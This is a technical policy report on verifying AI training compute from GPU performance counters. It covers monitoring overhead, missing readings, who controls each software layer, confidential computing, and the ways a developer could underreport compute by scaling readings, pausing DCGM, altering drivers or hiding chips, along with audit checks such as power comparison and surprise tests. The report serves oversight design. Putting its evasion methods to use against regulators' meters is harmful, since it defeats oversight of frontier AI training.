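Each clock reading captures only a moment, but Wassermann and colleagues found that one reading a minute was good enough for jobs that ran for two hours and left the GPU inactive at most 20% of the time. Large training runs usually last much longer, so one reading a minute should be enough for them too.

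### Overhead and data volume

| System | Interval | Reported overhead | Volume of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, 3,936 CPU nodes | 10 minutes | About 0.1% | 60 GB a month |
| Stampede, CPU nodes | 10 minutes | Under 0.1% | 2.5 GB a day after processing |
| Blue Waters, 27,648 nodes | 1 minute | No significant effect on running time in tests | 55 GB a day, plus 93 GB for CPU counters |
| Princeton, 319 A100s | 0.1 seconds | 0.9% of one CPU core; negligible on GPUs | No figure |
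| Perlmutter, 7,168 A100s | 10 seconds | No figure | Billions of readings in three months |
| Aachen, 208 H100s | 1 minute | No figure | About 8.4 million readings per metric in four weeks |

The Stampede figure is an estimate based on the collector's running time, which is about half a second every ten minutes, or 0.08%. At Princeton, Sheinberg and colleagues read DCGM ten times a second but kept the overhead low by writing the collector in a few hundred lines of C and saving readings in batches of 600. The university's administrators allowed it on a production cluster because its overhead was low. A crash could lose up to a minute of unsaved readings, which hardly matters for a long run.

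These percentages might understate the effect on a large job, because a short delay on one node can hold up all the others. Brandt and colleagues warn against predicting the slowdown of large programs from small benchmarks. No one seems to have published a test on a large AI training run.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A meter that recorded tensor activity and clock speed for 100,000 GPUs every ten seconds, at eight bytes per value, would produce about 14 GB a day before adding timestamps and labels. Blue Waters produced about ten times as much monitoring data per day a decade ago.

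### Missing and discarded readings

None of these centers seems to have published the share of expected readings that never arrived. Brandt and colleagues give the most detailed account of the causes. The connection to the database on Blue Waters could not handle the full 55 GB a day and lost part of it. The team solved this by sending only a 15 GB selection and storing the rest separately. Network congestion delayed some readings by tens of seconds. An upgrade to Nvidia's monitoring library stopped GPU collection from working properly, and after one restart the system failed to store readings from some nodes.

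Some of these losses can bias a total. When a node ran short of memory, its operating system sometimes shut down the collector to free some, so nodes running jobs that used a lot of memory probably lost more readings than idle ones. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) similarly explains that DCGM readings often disappear because a driver has reset or a GPU has become inaccessible. The collector may go on reporting the node's other GPUs, which makes the loss look like ordinary noise.

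Lost readings are also easy to miss. Brandt and colleagues note that a sum over thousands of nodes looks normal even when some have stopped reporting, so they attach the number of readings to each total. Their system also stored zeros for hardware a node lacked. A compute meter should not do this, because a zero could then mean an idle GPU, a missing GPU or a failed collector.

On Perlmutter, implausible values made up less than 0.0001% of the records. The researchers deliberately discarded far more: readings that matched no job, jobs that staff had submitted, jobs that had failed or been canceled, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs whose average counter value was below 1%. These choices are sensible for a study of typical scientific work, but a compute meter would have to keep all of these readings. A failed training job may have run for weeks, and an inspector would want an explanation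 for activity that matches no job.

If the number of missing readings is known, the error they can cause is limited. Suppose 2% of readings are missing and the rest show an average tensor activity of 40%. Activity in the missing periods could have been anywhere from zero to 100%, so the true average lies between 39.2% and 41.2%. If the gaps are filled with the 40% average, the true total can be at most 2% lower or 3% higher than the estimate, assuming a steady clock. A regulator could require providers to count unexplained gaps at full activity, so that losing readings would never lower the declared total.

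### When users need the counters

Continuous monitoring often competes with users' own profilers for the same hardware counters, and most centers give the users priority. On Ranger, if a user had changed a counter's settings, TACC Stats left them in place and ignored the counter's values. Blue Waters did the same while the job was running, then restored its own settings.

On GPU systems, users may have to turn the monitoring off. NERSC's *NVIDIA profiling tools* tells them to pause DCGM on every node before starting Nsight Compute and to resume it afterwards. According to Nvidia's documentation, a pause applies to everything the node's monitoring service collects from the profiling counters. Profiling one GPU on a Perlmutter node therefore interrupts the tensor readings for all four. If the user forgets to resume DCGM, the gap could continue into the next job.

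The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) handles the conflict between DCGM and profilers through its scheduler. Since March 2023, users have been able to request a profiling option that disables DCGM on the nodes assigned to their job, according to OSC's *Nsight GPU profiler not working due to DCGM conflict*. This is better for a meter because the request can leave a record of who caused the gap in the readings and when. Commercial clouds have the same conflict, and Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* describes how customers can switch off the affected readings while they profile.

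GPM may make these pauses unnecessary on the H100 and later chips, if other centers confirm Aachen's finding that it does not interfere with profilers.

### Centers and regulated developers

This record is good evidence that an honest operator can collect counter readings from thousands of GPUs with little overhead. It is also evidence that the readings are useful, because they revealed idle hardware that job records listed as in use.

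The centers' experience is much weaker evidence that anyone could trust readings from a developer with something to hide. A supercomputing center owns the machines, controls their operating systems and measures the work of outside users. It has no legal threshold to stay below. Funding agencies read its reports, so it might benefit from making its machines look busy, but TACC published a figure of 3.5% of peak for Ranger. A regulated developer that owns its cluster would run the jobs, control the collector and write the report, and it could benefit from reporting a lower total.

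Honest operators lose readings through software upgrades, restarts and profiling, so an inspector could not treat every gap as a sign of fraud. A developer that wanted to underreport its compute could therefore pass off some deliberate gaps as accidental. Assuming that the chips ran at full activity whenever readings were missing would remove the reward for creating gaps, but it would not stop a collector from reporting every ten seconds with numbers that were too low.

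## Tracing who controls a reading, from the register to the report

A collector that sends false numbers on schedule is only one way to lower a reading. Every value passes through several layers between the chip and the regulator, and a developer that owns its machines controls most of them. Nvidia protects the GPU's firmware well, but this does little to secure a meter, because the owner can use ordinary commands to stop the counters or change what they count. Nvidia's strongest protection for the software around the GPU turns the counters off.

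### The path of one reading

Suppose an H100 runs at 1,700 MHz with its tensor cores active in 40% of cycles. Over one second, a register that counts active tensor cycles on one SM advances by 680 million, while the clock advances by 1.7 billion cycles. The driver on the host computer sets up the register and collects the count, probably with help from firmware on the GPU. Nvidia's software divides the active cycles by all cycles and averages over the SMs, and DCGM publishes 0.400. A monitoring agent, a small program on the same computer, reads that value, adds the time and the GPU's number, and sends it to a database. Months later, someone adds up millions of these rows and reports a total in FLOP.

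To make a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 10^25, a developer would have to change 0.400 to 0.080 and shrink every other row by the same factor. The developer could do this with one command in the database, or with one added line of code in the agent that multiplies each value by 0.2 before sending it. A tamper-evident log would expose a later change to the database but not a change in the agent, because the log protects only the values it receives.

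Altering the driver takes more skill, but the false values would then reach more programs. An inspector might check the developer's numbers with a second agent, or even a second copy of DCGM, but either would get its data through the altered driver and report the same false values. The clock speed used to convert tensor activity into FLOP also comes through the driver.

### Reserving and programming the counters

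Nvidia publishes part of its driver's source code, including header files, which list commands and their parameters but don't contain the code that carries them out. According to the header for an older profiling interface, a program must first reserve the GPU's performance monitor. The reservation can cover the whole GPU or only one context, the separate state that the GPU keeps for a program.

Any new request fails if another program has already reserved the whole GPU. A request for the whole GPU also fails if another program has reserved a single context. A program that profiles only its own work could therefore keep a fleet monitor that uses this interface from starting. The program holding the reservation can release it at any time.

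Nvidia's header for a newer interface lists more of the steps. A program reserves the counting hardware, sets up a stream for the results and runs "register operations", which presumably select the events to count. It releases the hardware when it has finished. Nvidia's driver code shows that the calling program supplies one memory buffer for the results and another for the number of unread bytes. Any software that can write to the first buffer can change the results once they are there.

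A profiler can also request that the driver turn off clock gating, a power-saving feature that stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. The driver keeps this setting until the profiler releases it, but Nvidia warns that other commands, or the driver itself, may interfere. Nvidia does not explain in the headers whether clock gating affects tensor activity. It might, if a cycle counter stops along with the clock it counts, so a tester should compare readings with clock gating on and off.

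The headers contain much less information about the firmware. Several commands in the newer header have a second, "internal" version, which suggests that the host part of the driver passes the request to other code, probably on the GPU. An outsider can't tell from the headers whether that code refuses certain settings or records when the counters stopped. Such a record would help an inspector, but there is no public sign that one exists. NVML GPM does not appear in the headers. Wassermann and colleagues found that its counters run continuously and do not conflict with profilers, so it may not depend on these reservations.

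An owner can go beyond the published commands, because the headers' MIT license allows anyone to change the code and an administrator can load an altered driver. Other Nvidia driver code sets the flag that determines whether profiling requires special privileges and builds the list of registers that ordinary programs may access. An owner who replaces the driver can change these rules, unless the firmware also enforces them.

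### Administrator permissions

In November 2018, Nvidia issued a security notice in response to "Rendered Insecure", a paper arguing that side-channel attacks on GPUs are practical. In a side-channel attack, someone learns a secret from a by-product of the computation instead of reading the data directly. For example, a program that shares a GPU with another could infer what the other program is doing from changes in the counters.

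Nvidia then restricted the counters to administrators, starting with driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, according to *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, its help page for the resulting error message. An administrator can lift the restriction for all users with a one-line setting. Crusoe, a cloud company, explains the procedure to its customers in *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, so they evidently have administrator rights on the machines they rent.

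This restriction protects users from each other, but it doesn't protect a regulator from the owner. It slightly favors the owner, because an inspector with an ordinary account can't read the counters until an administrator allows it.

Driver version R610 introduced separate permissions for profiling one's own context, profiling the whole device and tracing the hardware. An administrator can now give a single account, such as an inspector's, access to the counters without giving it full control of the machine, but can withdraw that access at any time. None of the three permissions separates reading a counter from configuring it, and a meter would need that separation. A developer might also refuse to grant device-wide access, because the counters could reveal details of its model.

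The new system also makes the settings harder to check. On older drivers, a status file shows whether only administrators can use the counters. Nvidia warns that on R610 and later, this file doesn't include permissions granted through the new system. The file can therefore list access as limited to administrators when every user has it, so an inspector has to check both the file and the new system's permissions.

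### Pausing and resetting the readings

The owner can interrupt the readings with DCGM's pause command, without altering the driver. DCGM collects its readings through a background process called the host engine, which can serve several monitoring programs at once, and according to Nvidia's documentation a pause affects all of them. If an inspector's agent and the developer's agent use the same host engine, the developer can blank both sets of tensor readings for every GPU that engine monitors. A script could also send the command whenever a particular job starts.

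An inspector can count the missing seconds only if the agent stores the blank values as blanks. The pause affects only the profiling readings, so clock speed and power draw should remain available.

In the Nvidia developer forum thread *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, someone with a cluster of A100s asked whether disabling DCGM could cause problems, and the reply was that disabling it temporarily is typically fine. That advice is sensible for a tuning tool but could not apply to a legal meter.

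Nvidia also decides which products provide readings. Nvidia's *DCGM Release Notes* say that one version began to allow profiling metrics on RTX-branded cards such as the A6000. Since this took only a DCGM update, the hardware could presumably already do the counting. Another update could remove a reading, so an inspector should record the DCGM version.

A reset is harder to notice than a pause because DCGM has no running total that would restart from zero. After a reset, the next valid average looks like any other, and the only trace in the readings may be a gap of a few seconds or minutes.

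### Firmware signing and secure boot

The firmware would be the hardest layer for an owner to replace. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain of checks that begins with a key fused into the chip. When the GPU starts, it checks each piece of firmware and runs only those that Nvidia signed. After the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

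An owner therefore can't install homemade firmware that reports a fifth of the true count without a flaw in the checks, a stolen signing key or Nvidia's cooperation. The owner might instead try to load an older version that Nvidia signed before discovering a flaw in it. Nertney and Mandakolathur include such rollback attacks among the threats that confidential computing should stop. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, systems using these security features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This might mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia advises against it.

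Signing proves who wrote the firmware, but not what requests the driver sent it. Genuine firmware would presumably carry out a valid request to release the counters or count a different event. The GPU's owner has little reason to attack the firmware, because it can send such requests or change the readings after they leave the GPU.

### What an attestation report covers

Secure boot protects the GPU but gives an outsider no evidence of this, which attestation is meant to provide. The GPU computes measurements, which are short fingerprints of its firmware and selected security settings, and signs a report of them with a key unique to that chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver release.

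The report covers loaded code and configuration, not counter values. An H100 has room for 64 measurements. Those of firmware and fixed settings must match values that Nvidia calculated in advance, which it can't do for a counter whose value depends on the customer's workload. The GPU also measures security events, errors and user policies, which have no such reference values, so Nvidia might be able to add a counter reading in a similar way. But its public descriptions of the report don't mention a signed counter reading. A valid report can show that a chip is a real H100 with a certain firmware version and security mode, but not how high its tensor activity was.

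A valid report from the GPU also doesn't verify the host part of the driver, DCGM or the monitoring agent, which all run on the CPU. They need a separate check, which the CPU can provide if they run inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the owner of the physical computer. Nvidia appears to support GPU attestation only on systems set up for confidential computing, so an ordinary training cluster would have neither check.

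### Confidential computing and the missing meter

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, says the Hopper generation extended this protection from CPUs to GPUs. Nvidia lists three modes for the H100.

| Mode | Performance counters | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|
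| CC-Off (ordinary operation) | Available to administrators | Apparently not supported |
| CC-On (full protection) | Disabled | Passes if the firmware and settings match Nvidia's references |
| CC-DevTools (for developers) | Available | Fails, and the GPU identifies its mode |

Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that CC-On disables the counters on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The hardware enforces this, so an altered driver would not re-enable them. Large training jobs face the same problem in Protected PCIe, Nvidia's mode for eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that this mode does not support profiling tools such as Nsight.

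In CC-On, the mode that best protects the software, an inspector can therefore verify the firmware but cannot read tensor activity. That reading is available in ordinary operation, but without an attestation report for the software that produced it. Lost speed is not the obstacle to a solution, since Nvidia measured minimal loss of throughput when it ran a language model in confidential mode on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, though training may behave differently.

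CC-DevTools looks like a compromise because it keeps the counters available. Nvidia warns in its Hopper release notes that attestation will fail in this mode, but a regulator could in principle write its own acceptance rules. If a signed report matched the references in everything except the mode, the inspector would know that the chip and its firmware were genuine and the counters available.

Nvidia's descriptions leave it unclear how much protection would remain. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all encryption paths stay enabled in CC-DevTools. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a copy of Nvidia talk slides hosted on a personal website, describes the protections as off, with the driver using the same paths as in CC-On. Both could be true if the GPU still encrypts its traffic but no longer blocks other access. CC-DevTools also lets the driver accept work immediately,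 while in CC-On it has to wait until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. An inspector would have to make sure no training began before the check.

The inspector would also have to trust the software inside the virtual machine. The developer could start from an image that the inspector had approved, with an official driver and a known monitoring agent, and the CPU could attest to that image. But only the driver in that virtual machine can use the GPU, so the training program would have to run there too, alongside the monitoring agent. A developer with administrator rights there could pause DCGM or edit the agent after the check. The image would have to deny the developer those rights, which would make ordinary debugging difficult. There seems to be no public example of such a setup for metering compute.

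### Who the protections serve

Another limitation of confidential computing is that it treats the customer only as the party to protect. It aims to stop the owner of a computer from reading or changing a customer's code and data, but a regulator that wants to know how much compute a cloud customer used has to treat the customer, as well as the owner, as a possible attacker.

When a cloud company assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the customer controls the driver, DCGM and the agent. The cloud company still controls the physical machine and its management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur include performance counters in the information technicians can normally get through this controller, but do not specify which ones. If tensor activity is among them, the cloud company could take a second reading without the customer's driver,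 and would have less reason than the customer to falsify it.

In CC-On, however, the GPU gives the controller only basic information about the card's health. This removes a possible independent source of readings along with the ordinary ones. A developer that owns its cluster controls both paths anyway. It also has physical access to the machines, and Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

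### Intel's choice for SGX enclaves

Intel made a similar choice for its CPUs. Its SGX feature lets a program run code in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system can't read. While a thread runs inside an ordinary enclave, the processor keeps that thread's activity out of the performance counters, again to prevent side-channel attacks. Developers can create a debug enclave in which the counters work, but its attestation report identifies it as such, and other software can read its memory.

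Intel restricts the counters only for code inside the enclave, while Nvidia's CC-On disables them for the whole GPU. The difference matters little for a compute meter, since the training program would run inside the protected area in both cases.

The similarity suggests that the conflict is more than an oversight Nvidia could fix with a small driver update. A counter detailed enough to help an engineer tune a program can also reveal something about that program. A meter needs far less detail, perhaps one total a day, so a redesigned counter could leak much less.

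### Control and evidence at each layer

The table assumes that the developer owns the machines. If it rents whole GPUs, it still controls everything from the driver to the report.

| Layer | Party in control | Evidence available to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Counter register | Nvidia designs it; the owner's software selects what it counts and when | Tests against work of known size; no signed reading |
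| GPU firmware | Nvidia writes and signs it; the owner can choose among signed versions | An attestation report, but only on systems set up for confidential computing |
| Driver | Nvidia supplies it; the owner can configure, alter or replace it | A comparison with the official release; attestation of the virtual machine if the CPU supports it |
| DCGM or NVML | Nvidia supplies it; the owner can configure or replace it, and can pause DCGM's profiling readings | Version and settings, as shown by the owner's machine; blank values during a pause |
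| Monitoring agent | The owner | The agent's code; readings from an inspector's own agent, which depend on the same driver |
| Database and report | The owner | Backups and job records; a tamper-evident log of the values that reached it |

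## Looking for falsified readings: what could be misreported and how it would show

An auditor who can't trust the software on a developer's machines can still compare its readings with facts the software doesn't control, such as the site's electricity use. The most useful comparisons depend on whether the reporting party wants the number to be low or high.

### Who gains from a false number

A developer near the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold gains by underreporting its compute, while a company that sells computing time can charge customers more by overreporting their use.

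The simplest physical check is to compare the claimed compute with the most the chip could have performed. In a day of BF16 work, an H100 can perform at most 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP (989 trillion FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds), and twice that in FP8, so any claim above the limit must be wrong. The check works much better against a seller who overstates compute than against someone who understates it, because a chip with a low reading may have been idle.

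Large falsifications should be easier to detect than small ones. A developer who reports a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP as 10^25 hides four fifths of it, which should cause discrepancies in several other records. But a developer whose run took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP has to hide only about 5% of it to report the same figure, and many counter readings are off by more than that without any tampering.

### Changed reports, disabled counters and missing chips

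It is easy to change a reading after it leaves the counter, but the false reading will contradict some other record, and sometimes the readings themselves will show an odd pattern. If someone has scaled every reading to a fifth of its true value, tensor activity never rises above 20%, even during large matrix multiplications that should push it above 90%. Declaring FP8 work as BF16 halves the compute total without changing the readings, so an auditor would have to look for the contradiction in the training software's settings or in a profile of its kernels.

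Anyone with administrator rights can easily switch a counter off, but this leaves blank or missing values. A counter reconfigured to record a different event is harder to notice because it still produces plausible numbers. To expose it, the auditor needs to check its readings against work of known size.

A developer can also report accurate readings from some chips and leave out the rest. The training run loses no speed, but the developer has to keep the extra chips out of purchase records, power bills and network diagrams, and rely on the staff to stay quiet. GPUs that train one model together exchange gradients, so network traffic may show listed machines sending data to unlisted ones. Splitting the work among several cloud companies makes this harder to see. Ansari points out that each provider's billing and usage records cover only its own machines, so an auditor would have to combine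 records from all of them.

### The cost of avoiding the tensor cores

A developer could also move arithmetic to the CUDA cores, which tensor activity doesn't cover. This is the only one of the four kinds of misreporting that slows the training itself. At 256 FLOP per cycle per SM instead of 4,096, the same arithmetic takes an H100 16 times as many cycles. The higher clock limit of 1,980 MHz makes up for a little of this and gives the CUDA cores a peak of

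132 × 256 × 1,980 million = 66.9 trillion FLOP/s

The tensor cores' 989 trillion is 14.8 times as much. If a developer moves a share h of the operations to units that are r times slower, and the two kinds of work don't overlap, the running time grows by a factor of

1 + h × (r − 1)

With r = 14.8, hiding a tenth of the work makes the run 2.4 times as long. Hiding four fifths makes it 12 times as long, so a run of 78 days would take more than two and a half years.

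These figures compare peak rates, but real training seldom comes close to the tensor cores' peak. If a job would average 40% of that peak on the tensor cores and could reach 80% of the CUDA cores' peak, the penalty r falls to 7.4, and hiding four fifths of the work makes the run about six times as long. If the job would use only 20% of the tensor cores' peak, the run would be about three times as long. The CUDA cores can also process 16-bit numbers in pairs, which might halve r again, while giving up FP8 would double it. So 16 is a reasonable first estimate of r, but r could be much lower for a badly optimized job.

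The longer run also uses more chip-hours and electricity, and its readings look strange, with busy SMs, high power draw and little tensor activity. DCGM reports the activity of the 32-bit units separately, and including that reading in the meter would remove most of the benefit of moving work to them.

### Fake GPUs and dummy servers

There seems to be no public case of a developer falsifying GPU counters to deceive an AI regulator. The closest cases involve people who faked the GPUs themselves.

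In April 2024, io.net, a network that rents out GPUs owned by many independent suppliers, found that people were trying to connect large numbers of fake GPUs. Its chief executive put the number at about 1.8 million, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. They overstated what they could supply because they hoped to earn cryptocurrency rewards. *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of notes on io.net's plans from that spring, says future rewards would depend on the FLOP/s a card could achieve.

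Some of the evidence came from users, who reported people selling "virtualized GPUs" made to collect the rewards, according to a post by the chief executive that Chainspot quotes. Critics had also noticed that the platform's GPU totals didn't agree with each other. In what appears to have been an earlier wave of fakes, io.net had sent heavy jobs to suspected GPUs, which failed to finish them because they had no processing power.

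The number of fakes remains uncertain. The 1.8 million is the company's own figure, published while outsiders were questioning its count of real GPUs. ABMedia reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Some of the lost connections belonged to genuine suppliers who had not yet restarted or updated their software, so the size of the drop doesn't show how many GPUs were fake.

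In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. According to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to stand in for real ones that had gone to China. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded people using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies' boxes, and the dummies allegedly passed an audit by the US Department of Commerce. The indictment also alleges that one auditor received photos and videos of the servers while enjoying paid entertainment elsewhere, according to the television station KEYT.

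If the allegations are true, the inspections failed because they relied on labels and pictures. A nonworking copy of a server can't multiply matrices, so even a short computing test on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the copies.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried for less than two years to use its software to restrict what owners could do with its chips. In February 2021 it announced that the driver for a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. The aim was to leave more cards for gamers, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* reports that Nvidia also said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop users from removing the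 limit.

Nvidia itself broke the limit within weeks. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes a development driver from which Nvidia had mistakenly left out part of the limiting code. Two German technology websites discovered this by measuring mining speed. The signature checks didn't help, because the driver had a valid Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies people already had kept working because the driver had no expiry date. Some other checks in the driver still worked, so the limit didn't disappear in every configuration.

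Outsiders then removed the limit from later cards. The mining company NiceHash reached 70% of full speed in August 2021 and announced a complete unlock for some cards in May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) and TechPowerUp. A Polish test site confirmed the result on one card, whose speed rose from 85–88 million to 117 million hashes (mining attempts) per second. Nvidia dropped the limiter from a driver in October 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining. PC Gamer measured an increase from 75 to 103 million hashes per second on the same model the Polish site tested, in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

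A compute meter's task is easier than the limiter's, because it only has to count work, not recognize one forbidden program. But the owners had a fairly small incentive to defeat the limiter. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, while a developer avoiding regulation of a frontier model could have much more at stake. The limiter's failures also came to light because miners and reviewers could see the speed and had reason to publish it, whereas a developer who defeated a compute meter would keep quiet.

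### A consistency check with numbers

Suppose a developer reports that 20,000 H100s ran for 78 days in BF16, at 1,700 MHz and an average tensor activity of 8%. The reported total is then 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Tensor activity was actually 40%, so the true total was 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The upper bound alone isn't enough to detect this. At their peak rate, the chips could have performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the developer has declared 7.4% of the maximum. That is low for a large training run but not impossible. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model training on 256 H100s whose tensor cores sat idle for most of each step because someone had left a debugging option on. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

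Power can separate a false low reading from an honest one. Suppose earlier tests on this cluster showed that each GPU drew 120 watts with no tensor work and 600 watts at 40% tensor activity. If power rises in a straight line between them, a GPU at 8% should draw

120 + (8 / 40) × 480 = 216 watts

The 20,000 GPUs would then have used about 8.1 million kilowatt-hours over the 78 days. But the site's electricity meter reading, minus the energy used by cooling and other equipment, is 22.5 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 600 watts per GPU. By the same line, 600 watts corresponds to 40% tensor activity and a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the estimated activity were wrong by a quarter, the total would be between 3.7 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold.

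The developer might reply that the GPUs were generating text for customers, which keeps memory busy and tensor cores mostly idle. Ansari notes that power alone can't identify the workload, so the auditor would look at memory activity, which should be high for most of the period if the explanation is true. Traffic between the GPUs should also differ, because training tends to produce a burst of gradient exchange across the whole cluster at every step, while machines serving separate customers don't need to synchronize with each other. The customers should also appear in billing records.

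The same check would miss a small falsification. Reporting 36% instead of 40% lowers the expected power by 48 watts, or 8%, which an error in the cooling estimate could easily hide. A developer with a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report it as 9.9 × 10^24 and would probably not be caught.

### Gaps and invented values

At one reading every ten seconds, the 20,000 GPUs should produce about 13.5 billion readings of tensor activity in 78 days. The auditor can count the missing readings, but their timing is more informative. Gaps caused by upgrades and crashed collectors have little to do with how hard the chips are working. If the site drew clearly more power during the gaps than at other times, the auditor should ask why readings were missing when the chips were busiest. Memory shortages like those on Blue Waters would be one innocent explanation.

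Gaps can hide only a small part of a run, because missing 80% of the readings would be obvious. A developer who wanted to hide more would have to fill the gaps with invented readings, which are often too regular. An H100's clock fluctuates even under a steady load, so a perfectly constant clock would need an explanation, as would the same sequence of small fluctuations on two different days. Locking the clock speed could explain the constant clock, but not the repeated sequence.

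### Surprise tests

An auditor can also send a GPU a job at an unpredictable moment, time the response on a separate clock and check the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents several such tests, developed for cases where neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted.

In the matrix test, the GPU multiplies two matrices generated from a fresh random number and the current time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The auditor can check that A × B = C without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random vector r and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with sides of 8,192, one comparison takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP, while the multiplication takes 1.1 × 10^12. In exact arithmetic, the probability that a wrong answer passes is at most 1 in 2 for one comparison and 1 in 32 for five. Five comparisons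 take less than 1/500 of the computation needed for the multiplication.

The response time also indicates how busy the GPU is. Monfared and colleagues ran hash puzzles, which are solved by trial and error, on a T4 GPU. The puzzles took longer when a small language model was running on the same chip, and longer still with a larger one. But the time for a single puzzle also depends on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the auditor would need about 100 puzzles to estimate the average time with a standard error of 10%. During that time, the chip would be working on puzzles instead of training.

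A memory test works well for chips that a developer has declared idle. The auditor fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks, without warning, for a calculation that depends on all of it. If the developer has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the data has to come back over a slower connection. Moving 64 GB at 64 GB per second adds at least one second to the response, which is easy to detect.

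These tests have a loophole that matters more to a regulator than to their designers. Monfared and colleagues accept an answer from any GPU of the same model, so an idle H100 could produce the answer in place of a busy or missing one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that might close this loophole. It measures how long each SM takes to reach different regions of memory, and the paper reports that the resulting map is a stable fingerprint of the individual chip. The program is meant for customers checking a cloud company, so an auditor would still need to find out whether an owner who controls the driver could imitate another chip's map.

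An auditor doesn't have to test every GPU. If 5% of the listed chips are fake, a random sample of 60 will include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

Sampling also limits the disruption. In a training run where all GPUs wait for one another, testing 20,000 GPUs every day for one second each, at separate times, would delay the run by more than five hours each day. Sixty tests would delay it by one minute. However, testing listed chips cannot reveal a chip that the developer has left off the list.

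### When one driver supplies every reading

Comparing DCGM's tensor, memory, link and power readings with each other helps catch a developer who edits one column of a database. It offers little protection against a developer who replaces the driver, because an altered driver could lower all of these readings together and keep them consistent.

| Check | What it can reveal | If an altered driver supplies all the GPU's readings |
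|---|---|---|
| Peak rate times time | Overstated work; the most that a developer could be hiding | Works if the chip count and dates come from another source |
| Tensor activity against the GPU's own memory, link and power readings | A change to one reading but not the others | Fails |
| Tensor activity against the site's electricity meter | Large underreporting | Works |
| Traffic recorded by network switches | Unlisted chips that took part in training | Works if the developer doesn't control the switches |
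| Missing readings | A paused or broken collector | Fails if the driver fills the gaps |
| Answer and response time in a surprise test | Fake or missing chips | Works if the auditor keeps the time |
| Counter reading during a surprise test | A scaled or reconfigured counter | Fails if the driver recognizes the test |

### A sensor outside the computer

An auditor can avoid relying on the driver by measuring the current supplied to each GPU. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of an H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on recordings of declared work (text generation, prompt processing and idling), and it flagged anything that looked different from those recordings.

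The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of text generation, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results come from only one GPU, but they are progress because earlier in 2026 Ansari had found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

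The detector's weak point is the set of recordings it learns from. Its alarm threshold depended on 340 windows of supposedly honest work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, the detector missed every window of one hidden training run and gave no sign of a fault. It still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a simple test would have suggested that it worked. An auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the detector with work that resembles what a developer might hide. Surprise tests of a counter also need to resemble such work, since a driver that lowers readings only during training could report an obvious test job correctly.

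An alarm means only that the GPU did something the developer had not declared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also doesn't measure total FLOP, so it can support a counter reading but can't replace it. Kimpson used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose owner is trying to defeat it.

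## Certifying a meter that runs on software: the model of legal metrology

A filling station, like an AI developer, could gain from a false reading on its own meter. It earns more if its fuel dispensers read too high, and software now computes many such readings. Legal metrology, the law of measurements used in trade and for other official purposes, controls the instrument instead of relying on its owner's honesty. An independent body examines the design, seals make tampering visible, and inspectors check that instruments in use still match the approved design.

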